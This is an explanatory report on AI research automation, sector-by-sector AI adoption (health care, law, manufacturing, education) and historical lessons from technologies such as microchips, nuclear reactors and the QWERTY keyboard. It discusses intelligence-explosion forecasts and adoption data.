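*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research? (2026)* describes the second test, from July. Agents had six days and thousands of dollars of computing power to work on the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. They did all the engineering without human help but made little progress on the questions, and the papers' authors firmly rejected both results. Both failures were clear and came in the same part of the job where models were weak in METR's tests. Still, two papers is a tiny sample, and authors may be hard on an approach that differs from their own.

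These results are compatible with a doubling of progress at Anthropic. People there still choose many of the research directions, and faster engineering lets them try more. Anthropic also has stronger models than the ones tested. But the results are evidence against the idea that AI could already replace the researchers.

Ordinary office work is not ahead of research either. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on tasks from Epoch's own work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. This is some evidence against Erdil and Barnett's view that AI will master a wide range of routine jobs well before research.

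Patel thinks the remaining gap in research will close quickly. Early in 2026, Patel would have said superintelligence was most of a decade or more away, but now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. A major reason was mathematics, where AI went from unreliable addition to solving a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous problems that each carry a million-dollar prize, within about three years. The philosopher Toby Ord replied that there is little evidence AI can ask deep new questions. Patel answers that AI developers need such questions less than mathematicians do, because they mainly want whatever makes their models better, whether or not they have a theory to explain it.

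Somebody still has to decide what counts as an improvement. *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026) suggests several measures that a machine can check, such as how well a model predicts text it has not seen. These measures make AI research easier to check than most jobs. But checking can take a great deal of computing power, because a method that helps a small model may not help a large one, and finding out requires training a large model.

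Erdil, who now works at Google DeepMind, debated Kokotajlo in November 2026. According to Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Erdil sees around a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo puts the chance at more than 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, but a 20% chance within about two years is still substantial. The two agreed on more than Patel had expected, and they differ mainly on whether a fixed pool of computing power can support many rounds of self-improvement.

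### Do experiments or labour limit research?

The answer depends on how well extra labour can make up for a shortage of experiments, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution. If the elasticity is 1, as in Cotra's square-root formula, enough extra labour can always make up for fixed computing power, but if it is below 1, research effort has a ceiling no matter how much labour is added. The table shows research effort for a fixed amount of computing power, assuming labour and experiments start out equally important.

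| Research labour | Elasticity 1 | Elasticity 0.7 | Elasticity 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times as much | 3.2 times the effort | 2.4 | 1.6 |
| 100 times as much | 10 | 3.7 | 1.6 |
| Unlimited | No limit | 5.0 | 1.6 |

Erdil and Barnett cite an estimate of 0.7 for the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital in American manufacturing. Nobody has a good estimate for AI research, but if the figure were similar, an intelligence explosion that relied on software alone would stop after less than a tenfold gain.

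Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, thinks Anthropic's speed-up rules out the strongest bottlenecks, because progress sped up even though computing power did not start growing faster. This fits the table, since a large speed-up from labour would be very hard to explain with an elasticity of 0.4. But Davidson considers a later bottleneck plausible. The first two columns are too close to tell apart at 10 times the labour with data as noisy as METR's, but they are far apart at 100 times.

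The next large rise in research labour would therefore be the decisive test. If labour goes from 10 to 100 times its old level while computing power stays on trend, effort should roughly triple if the elasticity is 1, but grow by only about half if it is 0.7. A developer could get some evidence sooner by giving two similar teams the same AI agents and one of them far more computing power. If the team with more computing power pulled far ahead, and its lead widened as the agents improved, experiments would be limiting progress. Even then, AI research could change before the wider economy. Davidson expects full automation to make progress two to three times faster even without an explosion.

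### Is value for the developer the same as value for the economy?

Erdil and Barnett's figures are about the whole economy, but a developer decides how to use its own computing power. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that an hour of computing is worth $10 to an insurer, which pays $3 for it. If the same hour spent on research would bring the developer $5 in later sales, the developer keeps it, even if the insurer's use would have done more for the economy. Developers do have this incentive to favor research. Most of Anthropic's revenue comes from its recent models, so a developer that falls behind in research soon loses sales. Secrecy also lets a developer keep more of the benefit of its research than most companies do, which is presumably why Anthropic redacted so much of METR's report.

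Customers still matter because their payments help buy the computing power that research uses, so AI use in other sectors and in AI research can grow together for some time. How developers divide computing power between research and customers would show which they value more. If the share for research rises while paying customers wait, additional computing power is worth more to developers in research. If developers move computing power from research to customers as models improve, Erdil and Barnett are right about developers' incentives as well as the size of the market.

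For the economy, the test is which change comes first. If a leading developer could do without its human researchers while American productivity was still growing at around 2% a year, the AI Futures Project would have been right about the order, whether or not an explosion followed. If productivity growth doubled for several years and AI took over much ordinary office work while developers were still competing to hire researchers, Erdil and Barnett would have been right.

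## Which sectors are likely to follow, and what could delay them?

In the American survey data, finance and professional services, both heavily regulated, rank near the top for AI adoption, while shops and restaurants, which don't need permission to use a chatbot, are below average. This does not support the common expectation that regulated sectors will adopt AI last. Regulation keeps AI out of particular decisions, such as what to prescribe, but does not restrict most of the paperwork around them.

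### Health care

According to Kent Applied, the share of health care and social assistance businesses that use AI rose from 18.1% in November 2025 to 27.6% in early October 2026, while the share of all businesses rose from 17.3% to 24.6%. These are a consultant's copies of government figures, but they look accurate. A Census Bureau article from May has a similar rate for all businesses, but none for health care. The Minneapolis Fed put health care at about 20% in the spring, close to Kent Applied's 21 or 22%.

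The rise looks bigger than it was because the first and last readings are both unusual. The rate was already 21.4% two weeks after the first survey, and it jumped by 2.8 points in the last one. Averaged over 12 weeks, the rate rose from 20.7% to 25.0% in health care and from 17.9% to 23.3% across all businesses, which include builders and restaurants. Health care's lead shrank from almost 3 points to less than 2. It was 0.4 points or less in the two rounds after the Bureau reworded its question in October.

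Health care's adoption rate was lower under an older version of the question, which covered only the use of AI in production. *Adoption of Artificial Intelligence in the Health Care Sector* (Nguyen, Whaley and colleagues, 2025) reports that 8.3% of health care firms said yes to that version in the first months of 2025, compared with 11.6% in finance, 15.1% in education and 19.2% in professional services. For a clinic, producing services mostly means treating patients, whereas the newer question also covers billing and marketing. The much higher rate since then suggests that a lot of the sector's AI is used for office work, though some of the increase is ordinary growth during 2025.

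*Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) analysed answers from 2,203 hospitals surveyed between April and October 2025.

| Paperwork and communication | Hospitals | Clinical uses | Hospitals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing notes from recorded visits | 73% | Predicting inpatients' risks | 70% |
| Billing | 53% | Finding high-risk outpatients | 59% |
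| Scheduling | 53% | Helping to read medical images | 55% |
| Suggesting billing codes | 45% | Supporting clinical decisions | 54% |
| Writing messages to patients | 42% | Recommending treatments | 41% |
| Requesting insurers' approval | 30% | Monitoring health | 39% |

Clinical uses of AI are fairly common, but most rely on predictive AI, such as software that estimates a patient's risk of sepsis. Hospitals have had versions of it for decades, and a doctor or nurse decides what to do about the estimate. The recent growth came from generative AI, which 32% of hospitals used in 2024 and 77% in 2025, mostly as "scribes" that turn a recording of a visit into a draft note. Generative AI has spread faster than electronic health records did in the 2010s, even though the records had large federal subsidies. A hospital counts as a user if it has the tool anywhere, so the figures are a poor guide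 to how many doctors use it.

The benefit of scribes has been modest so far. *Artificial Intelligence and Clinician Burnout in the United States*, a review, describes a randomized trial in which scribes cut the time doctors spent on notes by about 9.5% but made clinically significant errors that doctors had to correct. Another review, *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI*, pooled several studies and could not rule out that scribes save no time, although some trials found that they made doctors less exhausted. Scribes probably spread quickly in hospitals because they are easy to introduce. Consistent with this, hospitals that keep their records in software from Epic, the market leader, were about 17 percentage points more likely to use AI than otherwise similar hospitals.

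Health care workers are less likely to use AI than other workers, even though health care businesses are slightly more likely to use it than other businesses. In a Census Bureau household survey from March 2026, about a third of health care workers had used AI at work in the previous week, compared with 41% of people in other occupations, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Health Care Workers Report Lower Workplace AI Use Than Peers* (2026). The gap was 12 points after adjusting for age, education, income and type of employment. Only about one person in ten responded to the survey, so the exact gap is uncertain. Businesses and workers may rank differently because a clinic counts as a user when its billing office uses AI, even if its nurses never do.

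### Utah's prescription experiment

Utah is testing whether AI can take over the small clinical decision to renew an existing prescription. Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that state officials waived the rules that stop AI from handling prescriptions, and that the federal Food and Drug Administration signalled that it would not intervene. A company called Doctronic now runs the AI system. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) limits it to about 190 common drugs and excludes controlled substances, injections and drugs that need routine blood tests. In the first phase, a doctor must review each renewal before it goes to the pharmacy.

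The memorandum also shows that missing records are a problem a better model would not solve. The AI system can see which drugs a patient has collected, but often not the patient's recent test results or a hospital's note that a drug should stop. Requiring full records would fix that but exclude many of the patients the program is meant to help, since about 22% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider. The state office chose to encourage record sharing without requiring it. It noted that pharmacists in most states can already extend some prescriptions in an emergency with no more information than the AI system has, but conceded that a pharmacist at least talks to the patient.

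Liability was another problem. Doctronic's terms of service said the company could not be held liable for malpractice and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. The office wanted Doctronic to delete the malpractice waiver and lift the cap for renewals. Both changes would raise Doctronic's loss from an undetected error (*L* in the adoption formula) and give the company more reason to be careful.

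In April 2026, Utah's medical licensing board recommended suspending the program, arguing that a renewal requires reassessing the patient. The program continued, but in November a practitioner still had to authorize every request (Tanner, 2026, *States split on regulating AI in medicine*). By the end of July, 22 states had passed 33 laws on AI in health care, so a company that satisfies Utah may have to start again in other states. Doctors' organisations are also resisting, and the American Medical Association's policy is that AI cannot be licensed as a physician (*Who can be licensed as a physician?*).

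Utah has since gone further, with a milder condition. TechSpot's *Utah will become first state to let AI examine patients* (2026) describes a one-year program in which AI examines people with mild-to-moderate acne and prescribes treatment without direct human oversight. Regulators will evidently let AI decide alone in some cases, starting with those where a mistake is unlikely to be fatal.

### Law and other licensed professions

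In law, accountancy and engineering, the first tasks for AI are searching and summarising documents and writing drafts. A licence usually restricts who may advise a client or sign the final document, but not who or what writes the draft. This lets a firm use AI throughout a case as long as a licensed person takes responsibility for the result, so even a heavily licensed sector can adopt AI early.

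The same arrangement limits how much time AI saves, because the person who signs has to check the work. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm for submitting court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. Confirming that a case exists is quick, but checking an argument can take nearly as long as writing it. Hourly billing is also an obstacle to adoption, because a firm that does ten hours of work in four may earn less unless it changes its prices.

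The high adoption rate for professional services may overstate adoption in law, because the category also includes companies that write custom software. The NC Department of Commerce's *How North Carolina Businesses Are Using Artificial Intelligence* reports that coding is an unusually common use of generative AI in professional services, at 24%, so programmers may account for part of the lead. Firms might also let AI draft contracts long before they let it agree to them, because it is unclear when an AI agent's actions legally bind the company using it.

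### Manufacturing, logistics and construction

Companies in these industries first use AI for office work. Most of what a factory or a haulage company does is production, distribution and sourcing, the functions that rank lowest for AI use in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*. Office use can still grow quickly. The Federal Reserve's *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy, Accessible Data* (2026) finds that, of the five industries it compares, workers' use of generative AI grew fastest in manufacturing.

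AI needs machines to do physical work, and these spread slowly. The Economic Innovation Group, a research organisation in Washington, notes that the first industrial robot went into a factory in 1961, and that sixty years later only 12% of American manufacturing establishments used robots. The share was only 31% even among makers of cars and other transport equipment. By comparison, the share of workers who used a computer at work doubled to about half between 1984 and 1997. Traditional robots repeat a fixed movement, so they mostly suit plants that make the same thing thousands of times. AI could change this by letting one robot handle many different objects.

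Two results from November 2026 suggest that it is starting to. Google DeepMind announced a new model, Gemini Robotics 2.5, and reported that, in a proof of concept, a humanoid robot running its models had picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96% success. That figure doesn't measure how fast the robot works, what it costs, or how much help it needs when it fails. If the 96% applied to each part and a kit had ten parts, about one kit in three would contain a mistake that someone would have to find.

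The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis tested whether general-purpose language models could control a humanoid robot in a simulation. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes across ten tasks. With so few episodes, its true success rate on those tasks could be anywhere from about 51% to 70%. That is impressive for a model that also writes code and essays, but simulations leave out worn joints, slipping parts, and people who walk into the robot's path, and failures in them cause no damage. DeepMind's robot worked in a real factory but used models made for robots, so neither test shows a general-purpose model doing useful physical work.

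Construction will probably be slower than manufacturing, because building sites differ from one another and change every day. Logistics falls in between, because warehouses are controlled spaces but vehicles share the road with the public. Even driverless taxis, which are far ahead of humanoid robots, faced new restrictions in 2026.

### Education and public administration

Education ranks among the leading sectors in the Census Bureau's survey, but the survey covers businesses, so it largely leaves out public schools. AI use also differs between universities and schools. The Technology Policy Institute's *Measuring AI Intensity by Occupation* divides each occupation's share of AI use by its share of employment. This ratio is 5.5 for university and college teachers but only 0.3 for school teachers, close to the 0.2 for health care practitioners. AI is well suited to the writing and research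 that university teachers do, but less so to the work of school teachers, who spend most of the day in a classroom with children.

In schools, the first tasks to be done with AI are preparing lessons, writing tests and answering parents. Teachers can use AI for all of these at home, regardless of what the school has bought. Student use depends on policy, and the two largest American school districts announced bans in September 2026. The obstacle to student use is doubt about whether AI helps children learn. A more capable model could increase that doubt because it would do their homework better.

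Much of the work in government offices, such as handling letters, forms and records, resembles work that banks and insurers already give to AI. But government offices buy software slowly, and a citizen who loses a benefit can usually demand reasons and appeal. Politics can also interrupt adoption suddenly, as when the dispute over military contracts led to the order that federal agencies stop using Claude.

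### Would a more capable AI spread faster?

In *AGI is not a milestone*, a 2025 essay, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI affects the economy only once people use it, and that use depends on good products, trained staff, reorganised firms and suitable laws. People and institutions make these changes at their own pace. Electricity, computing and the internet took decades to spread, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to take decades too.

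Their argument is strongest where errors are dangerous. They write that no AI system, however capable, can do a medical researcher's whole job unless society lets it run large experiments on people, which society should not and will not do. Their longer paper, *AI as Normal Technology*, adds that a system's performance in tests is a poor guide to its safety in use. Its example is Epic's tool for predicting sepsis, which looked accurate in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases when hospitals used it. Discovering this required using the tool on real patients over time, and a more capable model would need the same kind of trial.

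Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the opposite argument in the 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. Today's models do parts of jobs, so firms have to rearrange the jobs around them. An AI system that could do everything a remote employee does would take over the job as it stands, reading the same emails, using the same software and asking a manager when it was unsure. Firms routinely hire remote staff without redesigning anything, so the reorganisation cost would fall to roughly the cost of training a new employee, paid once for any number of copies. The same system could work as a claims handler, a paralegal or a hospital billing clerk, so it could enter many sectors at once. Aschenbrenner thought it might arrive while firms were still working out how to use weaker models, which would make the change sudden.

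The history of the electric motor is a weaker objection to this than it first appears. Swapping a steam engine for a motor saved only fuel, a tiny part of a factory's costs. Wages are a much larger cost, so replacing a worker with AI could be profitable even if the firm changed nothing else.

A better objection is that employers don't trust new staff on ability alone. They also rely on references, sometimes a licence, and the fact that an employee has something to lose. Employees also make different mistakes, whereas a thousand copies of one model may all make the same mistake on the same day. For similar reasons, Narayanan and Kapoor are "extremely skeptical" that agents could bypass careful evaluation. However, a firm might need only a few weeks, rather than decades, to evaluate an agent that handles claims.

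Current data can't settle the dispute. Most firms that use AI have made no operational changes to support it, according to the NC Department of Commerce. This is weak evidence for Aschenbrenner's view, because most of these firms use AI for writing and searching, which don't require a company to reorganise. The rapid spread of AI scribes through hospitals shows that a cautious sector can adopt a tool within a year or two when a doctor checks every result, but it doesn't show what happens without that check.

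Three kinds of evidence would be more useful:

- **The order of sectors.** If a remote-worker AI spreads as Aschenbrenner expects, adoption should jump wherever there are many remote jobs, including the back offices of builders and government agencies. The close link between a sector's AI use in 2017 and its AI use now should weaken. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, the same sectors should stay ahead.
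- **Remote jobs with different risks.** An AI system can handle hotel bookings or renew prescriptions without leaving the computer. Suppose it became as accurate as people at both. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument implies that prescriptions would still lag by years, while Aschenbrenner's implies that the gap would soon close.
- **The time from purchase to unsupervised work.** If it falls from months to days as models improve, reorganisation was the main obstacle, and capability can remove it. If it barely changes, the delay comes from testing, law or trust.

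On the second point, Utah's experience so far favours Narayanan and Kapoor, because renewing a prescription is about as close to a complete remote task as any in medicine, and a person still approves every renewal. The acne program could become evidence against them if it goes well and other states copy it. The question is open for ordinary office work because no public model can yet do a whole remote job reliably.

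Many firms don't see a use for AI. Among American businesses with no plans to adopt it, the most common reason is that it is "not applicable" to them, followed by not knowing what it can do. Fewer cite cost or technical difficulty. Some of these firms are right. A two-person roofing company, for example, may have little use for a chatbot. Others might change their minds quickly if AI could answer the phone, schedule jobs and send invoices.

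### A likely order

AI models like today's or somewhat better will probably do a substantial share of the work in **law and other licensed office professions** first. The work is mostly text, a licensed person can sign off on it, and adoption is already high. This seems about 80% likely, and most of the doubt comes from the lack of separate figures for law.

**Health care** will probably be the second sector to adopt general-purpose AI (about 60% confidence), almost entirely because of its paperwork. In nearly every branch of medicine, AI will very likely (perhaps 90% confidence) handle paperwork before it makes decisions alone.

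**Education and public administration** are likely to be third (about 50% confidence). Government offices have more work that suits AI than hospitals do, and could overtake them if agencies bought software faster. Schools may choose to adopt AI later.

**Manufacturing, logistics and construction** are likely to adopt general-purpose AI last (about 75% confidence), with construction the last of the three. Their offices will adopt it much earlier than their workshops and sites. This forecast is most likely to be wrong if robots like the one at Mercedes-Benz become cheap and reliable within a few years.

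If an AI system could do a whole remote job, the first three sectors (law firms, hospital offices and government departments) might adopt it at nearly the same time. Builders, who come fourth, would still have to wait for someone to make the robots.

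## Did first uses leave lasting marks on earlier technologies?

The order in which sectors adopt AI matters more if early users influence what later users get. There is good historical evidence that early buyers can speed up a technology's development, and weaker evidence that they can change its direction. Nuclear power is probably the best example of a lasting change of direction, though it is unclear whether reactors are worse as a result.

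### Why both sides invest too little

The 1992 paper in which Bresnahan and Trajtenberg defined general-purpose technologies also contains a model of how such a technology and its uses improve each other. One sector makes the technology, such as microchips, and decides how good to make it. Each application sector buys chips and decides how much research to do on its own products. An application sector's profit is

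*V*(*w*, *z*, *T*) − *C*(*T*)

where *w* is the price of the chip, *z* is its quality, *T* is the level of the sector's own technology, and *C*(*T*) is the cost of reaching that level. The crucial assumption is that a better chip makes the sector's own research more worthwhile. Smaller transistors, for example, give a hearing-aid maker a reason to redesign its hearing aids. The reverse is also true, because customers with more advanced products will pay more for a better chip.

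Each side receives only part of the benefit of its research, so both do too little. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a chip maker could improve its chip at a cost of 10, and a radio maker could redesign its radio at a cost of 6. Either change alone is worth 4, the two together are worth 18, and the companies split the value equally. If the chip improves, the radio maker will redesign its radio, because its share rises from 2 to 9. But the chip maker won't go first even if it knows the radio maker will follow, because its share of 9 would be less than its cost of 10. The radio maker won't go first either, because redesigning its radio for the old chip would bring it only 2. Neither company invests, so they miss a joint gain of 2.

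Changing the chip's price doesn't solve the problem. If the chip maker sells at cost, its customers have the right incentive to innovate but the chip maker has none. If it charges each customer the full value of the chip, the customers have no incentive.

More customers do help. If a television maker is in the same position as the radio maker, a better chip can bring the chip maker 18 instead of 9, so all three companies gain if they all invest. The radio maker is better off because the television maker exists, even though the two never trade. However, all three may hold back if the chip maker is unsure that its customers will follow, because it would lose 6 if neither did. A large buyer could remove this risk by guaranteeing the chip maker a little more than 6. The chip would then improve, and both customers would redesign their products.

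An early buyer can therefore start a process that continues without that buyer. The buyer's identity may not matter much. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg think it was a coincidence that a government did this for microelectronics, since IBM and the Bell telephone system also paid for fundamental advances. In the nineteenth century, railways did the same for steel.

### A first use can reveal a better one

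The companies in this example know about each other, but real inventors often have no idea who might use their work. Bresnahan (2012), in *Generality, Recombination, and Reuse*, adds this ignorance to the model. Suppose a company can invent A at a cost of *r*, and A is worth *V*(A) on its own. If someone else invents a complementary use, B, the combination is worth a further *V*(A,B), and the inventor of A gets a share *s* of that. The inventor thinks there is a chance *k* of finding a suitable B. The expected gain from inventing A is

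*V*(A) − *r* + *sV*(A,B)*k*

Let *V*(A) be 6, *r* be 8, *V*(A,B) be 20 and *s* be 0.4. If *k* is 0.1, the inventor would expect to lose 1.2 by inventing and so does nothing, but if *k* is 0.6, the expected gain is 2.8. Invention becomes worthwhile once *k* is above 0.25.

Stronger patents would help little here. With *k* at 0.1, the inventor of A would break even only by keeping all 20, which would leave nobody a reason to invent B. Finding out whether B exists would help more. Once someone sells B, other inventors can see the demand for it, so *k* rises. A first use can redirect invention this way even if it is not worth much itself.

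Bresnahan calls it an "inversion" when a less valuable use comes first and leads to a more valuable one. His main example is the computer. In the 1940s, scientists and engineers, often with military money, built electronic computers to calculate artillery tables and design the hydrogen bomb. They knew what such a machine would be worth because they were going to use it themselves. IBM already sold office machines, but it mostly kept investing in mechanical and electromechanical equipment until about 1951, when it began to see the computer's potential in business. Over the next half-century, businesses were willing to pay far more for computers than scientists were.

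In 1978 Apple suggested that people could use the Apple II for games, teaching and household budgets, and eventually to control burglar alarms. Its screen fit only 40 characters on a line, which was enough for games but awkward for word processing and spreadsheets. Other companies then produced the spreadsheet VisiCalc and the word processor WordStar, which turned the personal computer into an office tool. Manufacturers soon had to rethink designs like the 40-character screen, so this mark of the computer's first uses did not last.

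Both examples depended on outsiders being free to build on the technology. The mathematician John von Neumann wanted everyone to have access to the design of the modern computer, and Apple let other companies write programs for its machine. But Bresnahan's examples are all successes. An invention whose first use never led to a better one would probably not appear in a history of important technologies, so we can't tell from these cases how often that happens.

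### How a lead of three can decide a market

Path dependence is the continuing influence of early events on later outcomes after the reasons for those events have gone. Lock-in is a strong form of it, in which switching to an alternative, even a better one, has become too costly. The economist Brian Arthur's standard model of lock-in first appeared in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983).

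Two technologies, A and B, compete for users who arrive one at a time in random order. Half of the users prefer A by 2 points and half prefer B by 2 points. Each technology also improves by 1 point each time someone adopts it, because its makers learn from experience. (Arthur's model works for any values, and these are chosen for simplicity.) The table shows how much better A is than B for each kind of user.

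| A's lead in adopters | For a user who prefers A | For a user who prefers B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | +2 | −2 |
| 1 | +3 | −1 |
| 2 | +4 | 0 |
| 3 | +5 | +1 |
| 10 | +12 | +8 |

When A leads by two, a user who prefers B finds the technologies equally good and, let's assume, picks B. When A leads by three, even users who prefer B pick A, so its lead keeps growing and every later user picks A too. The same happens if B gets three ahead. On average, it takes only nine users for one technology to reach a lead of three, and each technology is equally likely to get there first.

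The better technology may lose. Suppose B would gain 2 points per adopter instead of 1. There is a one-in-eight chance that the first three users all prefer A, and if they do, every later user will choose A. After 100 users, A will have gained 100 points, while B would have gained 200. A government could try to correct this with a subsidy, but the cost rises quickly as A's lead grows. Persuading a user who prefers B to choose it takes just over 1 point when A leads by three, and more than 8 when A leads by ten.

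Lock-in is less likely if the technologies stop improving with use, because they can then share the market. If a technology gets worse or more expensive as it spreads, there is no lock-in. Hydroelectric power is an example, since builders use the best dam sites first.

Arthur also assumes that nobody owns A or B, whereas an owner can offer early users a low price to get ahead. Eric Schmidt, formerly of Sun Microsystems, said that Sun launched the programming language Java "based on Arthur's ideas", according to the Santa Fe Institute's *W. Brian Arthur*. If companies deliberately compete for the lead, the owner of the better technology has a good chance of winning, because it can usually afford to spend more. But users' expectations can make lock-in worse. *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989), which presents a later version of the model,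 notes that people who try to predict what others will choose may strengthen an early lead.

Lock-in can also end. *Reallocating innovative resources around growth bottlenecks* (Bresnahan and Yin, 2010) describes how IBM's mainframes, the large central computers that companies used for their records, dominated business computing for decades. Rivals could not sell IBM's customers a direct replacement, so they made smaller computers for users whom the mainframe did not suit, such as scientists and engineers. Those computers eventually became good enough to compete for IBM's customers. The change was slow, and it happened only because the other users would pay enough to fund a rival technology.

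### Microchips

To test these theories, we need to distinguish a head start from a lasting change of direction. An early buyer gives a technology a head start if the same designs would have arrived anyway, but later. It changes the technology's direction if later users get a different design than they otherwise would have, and keep getting it after the early buyer no longer has any influence.

The integrated circuit, which puts many electronic components on one piece of silicon, had an unusually dominant first customer in the American government. John Tilton's 1971 history of the semiconductor industry reports that the government bought all the integrated circuits made in the United States in 1962, 72% in 1965 and 37% in 1968. Over those six years, the average price fell from $50 to $2.33. The main early uses were the guidance computers of the Minuteman II missile and the Apollo spacecraft,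 which had to be light and reliable at almost any price.

The Defense Department's purchases of electronic components fit Bresnahan and Trajtenberg's model well. The department wanted components well beyond what anyone could make at the time, and it took on some of the risk by promising to buy them. Manufacturers gained experience, prices fell, and civilian buyers followed. Prices might have fallen without the military, since IBM and the telephone system also needed better electronics, but probably not as early.

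There is much less evidence that the military changed the direction of the technology. Jack Kilby of Texas Instruments and Robert Noyce of Fairchild invented the integrated circuit in 1958 and 1959, while the US Army was paying for a different way to shrink electronics, stacking small ceramic wafers. The military dropped that approach and bought integrated circuits instead. Later designs often came from civilian demand. Intel's first microprocessor, released in 1971, began as an order from a Japanese calculator maker.

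Military buying therefore mostly gave the chip itself a head start. It may have had a more lasting effect on who made chips, because it gave young American companies sales and experience before they had many civilian customers.

### Nuclear reactors

Most nuclear power stations use light-water reactors, in which ordinary water both cools the fuel and slows the neutrons to keep the reaction going. Other designs use heavy water, which contains a heavier form of hydrogen, or slow the neutrons with graphite and cool the fuel with gas. Cowan (1990), in *Nuclear Power Reactors*, argues that light water became dominant largely because the US Navy adopted it early and did much to develop it for submarines, even though engineers considered other designs better for power stations.

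Light-water reactors suited submarines well because they could be made compact. The Navy also tried a reactor cooled by liquid sodium in the submarine *Seawolf*, but the reactor leaked and the Navy replaced it with a light-water one. The Navy's reactor team then directed the project to build the first large civilian nuclear power station in the United States, which opened at Shippingport, Pennsylvania, in 1957. Its design grew out of plans for an aircraft carrier. In the 1960s, Westinghouse and General Electric sold light-water power stations at fixed prices that lost them money but helped attract buyers before rival designs were ready.

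Arthur thought this pattern was more common than a random early lead. People adopt a technology because it suits conditions at the time, and by the time conditions change, they have built too much around it to switch easily. In the model, a lead of three represents the Navy placing the first three orders. Every electricity company would then choose light water, even if it would otherwise have preferred another design by 2 points.

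The light-water reactor is a better example of a lasting change of direction than the microchip. Power stations on land don't need a reactor small enough for a submarine, yet more than four-fifths of the world's power reactors still use light water, some 70 years after the Navy chose it. There were serious alternatives, since Britain and France built gas-cooled reactors and Canada built heavy-water ones.

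However, those alternatives also give some reason to doubt that light water was a mistake. Britain's second generation of gas-cooled reactors ran years late and far over budget. France switched from its own gas-cooled design to light water in 1969, partly because light water looked cheaper. Cowan's supporters can reply that it looked cheaper because the Navy had already paid to develop it. That may be right, but nobody has spent as much on the alternatives, so we don't know how good they would have become.

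Cheap fuel is a rival explanation for light water's success. Light-water reactors need enriched uranium, and the United States could supply it more cheaply than most countries could make it, because it had already built huge enrichment plants for its nuclear weapons. If this explanation is right, first uses still left a mark, but they included bombs as well as submarines.

The difference between chips and reactors probably comes largely from how often buyers choose again. A chip maker could bring out a new design within a year or two, and a customer could test it cheaply. A nuclear power station costs billions of dollars and runs for decades, so electricity companies had few chances to try another design and good reason to buy one that others had already tested.

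### The argument over the keyboard

The most famous example of lock-in is the QWERTY keyboard. According to Arthur, Christopher Sholes arranged the letters in 1873 to stop his typewriter from jamming. Typists learned QWERTY, employers bought machines that typists could use, and other manufacturers copied the layout. Modern keyboards can't jam this way, but they still use QWERTY. Arthur called the layout "manifestly inefficient" and mentioned a report that the one August Dvorak invented in 1932 was 35% faster.

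The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis disputed this story in *The Fable of the Keys* (1990). They found that much of the evidence for Dvorak's layout came from Dvorak himself, and that he was probably involved in a favourable US Navy study in 1944. In a better-controlled government test in 1956, typists who retrained on his layout took more than 25 days to regain their old speed. They then improved less with further practice than typists who stayed with QWERTY. Later studies of finger movements suggested that Dvorak's layout had an advantage of only a few percent.

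Supporters of Dvorak's layout claimed that retraining would pay for itself within about ten days of work. Liebowitz and Margolis also argued that if this were true, any large employer could have profited by retraining its own typists, whatever other companies did. Almost none retrained them, which suggests that the gain was small. This argument is weaker for a technology that people must share. A railway, for example, can't profit from a better track width if its trains then can't run on its neighbours' lines.

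In later work, Liebowitz and Margolis separated path dependence into three kinds. In the first, an early event decides between options that are about equally good, such as which side of the road to drive on. In the second, people make a sensible choice with the information they have and regret it when they learn more. In the third, people stay with a worse option even though they know of a better one that would be worth the cost of switching. Liebowitz and Margolis count only the third kind as a market failure, and they think convincing examples are rare. Light-water reactors would probably belong to the second kind, if they were a mistake at all.

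The same objection applies to videotape. Early VHS tapes could record for two hours and Beta tapes for only one, which mattered a great deal to people who wanted to record a film. Yet IIASA, the research institute in Austria that published Arthur's 1983 paper, describes VHS as having beaten Beta even though Beta was technologically better.

The economic historian Paul David, who had helped make the keyboard example famous, replied that path dependence requires only that an outcome depend on earlier events, whether or not the outcome is bad. Few people doubt that the typewriters of the 1870s influenced the layout of modern keyboards. David also thought it was a mistake to count only errors that people could have corrected at the time. Even if nobody knew enough to choose better, society still bore a loss, and a policy of testing more options first might have reduced it.

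Railway track width is a stronger example than the keyboard. The encyclopedia article *Path Dependence* explains that a track width is more valuable to a railway when more of its connecting lines use the same one. The world's most common width comes from the coal wagonways of north-east England, though many nineteenth-century engineers would have preferred a wider track. But railways can sometimes overcome this lock-in by coordinating. In 1886, railways in the American South changed the width of more than 11,000 miles of track in about two days.

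The sceptics seem right that people have exaggerated the harm from lock-in, and that the claim that an inferior technology won needs better evidence than a good story. Their case against the keyboard example is much weaker against the claim that early choices persist.

### Advertising was AI's first big business

AI had its own profitable first uses before language models became popular. Bresnahan's *Artificial Intelligence Technologies and Aggregate Growth Prospects* (2021) describes two large-scale uses, user interfaces and systems that match consumers with products. These brought in hundreds of billions of dollars without replacing human workers task by task. For example, no team had been choosing an advertisement for each visitor to Facebook.

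Bresnahan (2024), in *What innovation paths for AI to become a GPT?*, argues that these early uses were narrow but extremely profitable, and that AI would need new inventions to become a general-purpose technology across much of business. The early uses succeeded where firms did not first have to rebuild their work around software and data (a "digital transformation"), which most other firms would have to do.

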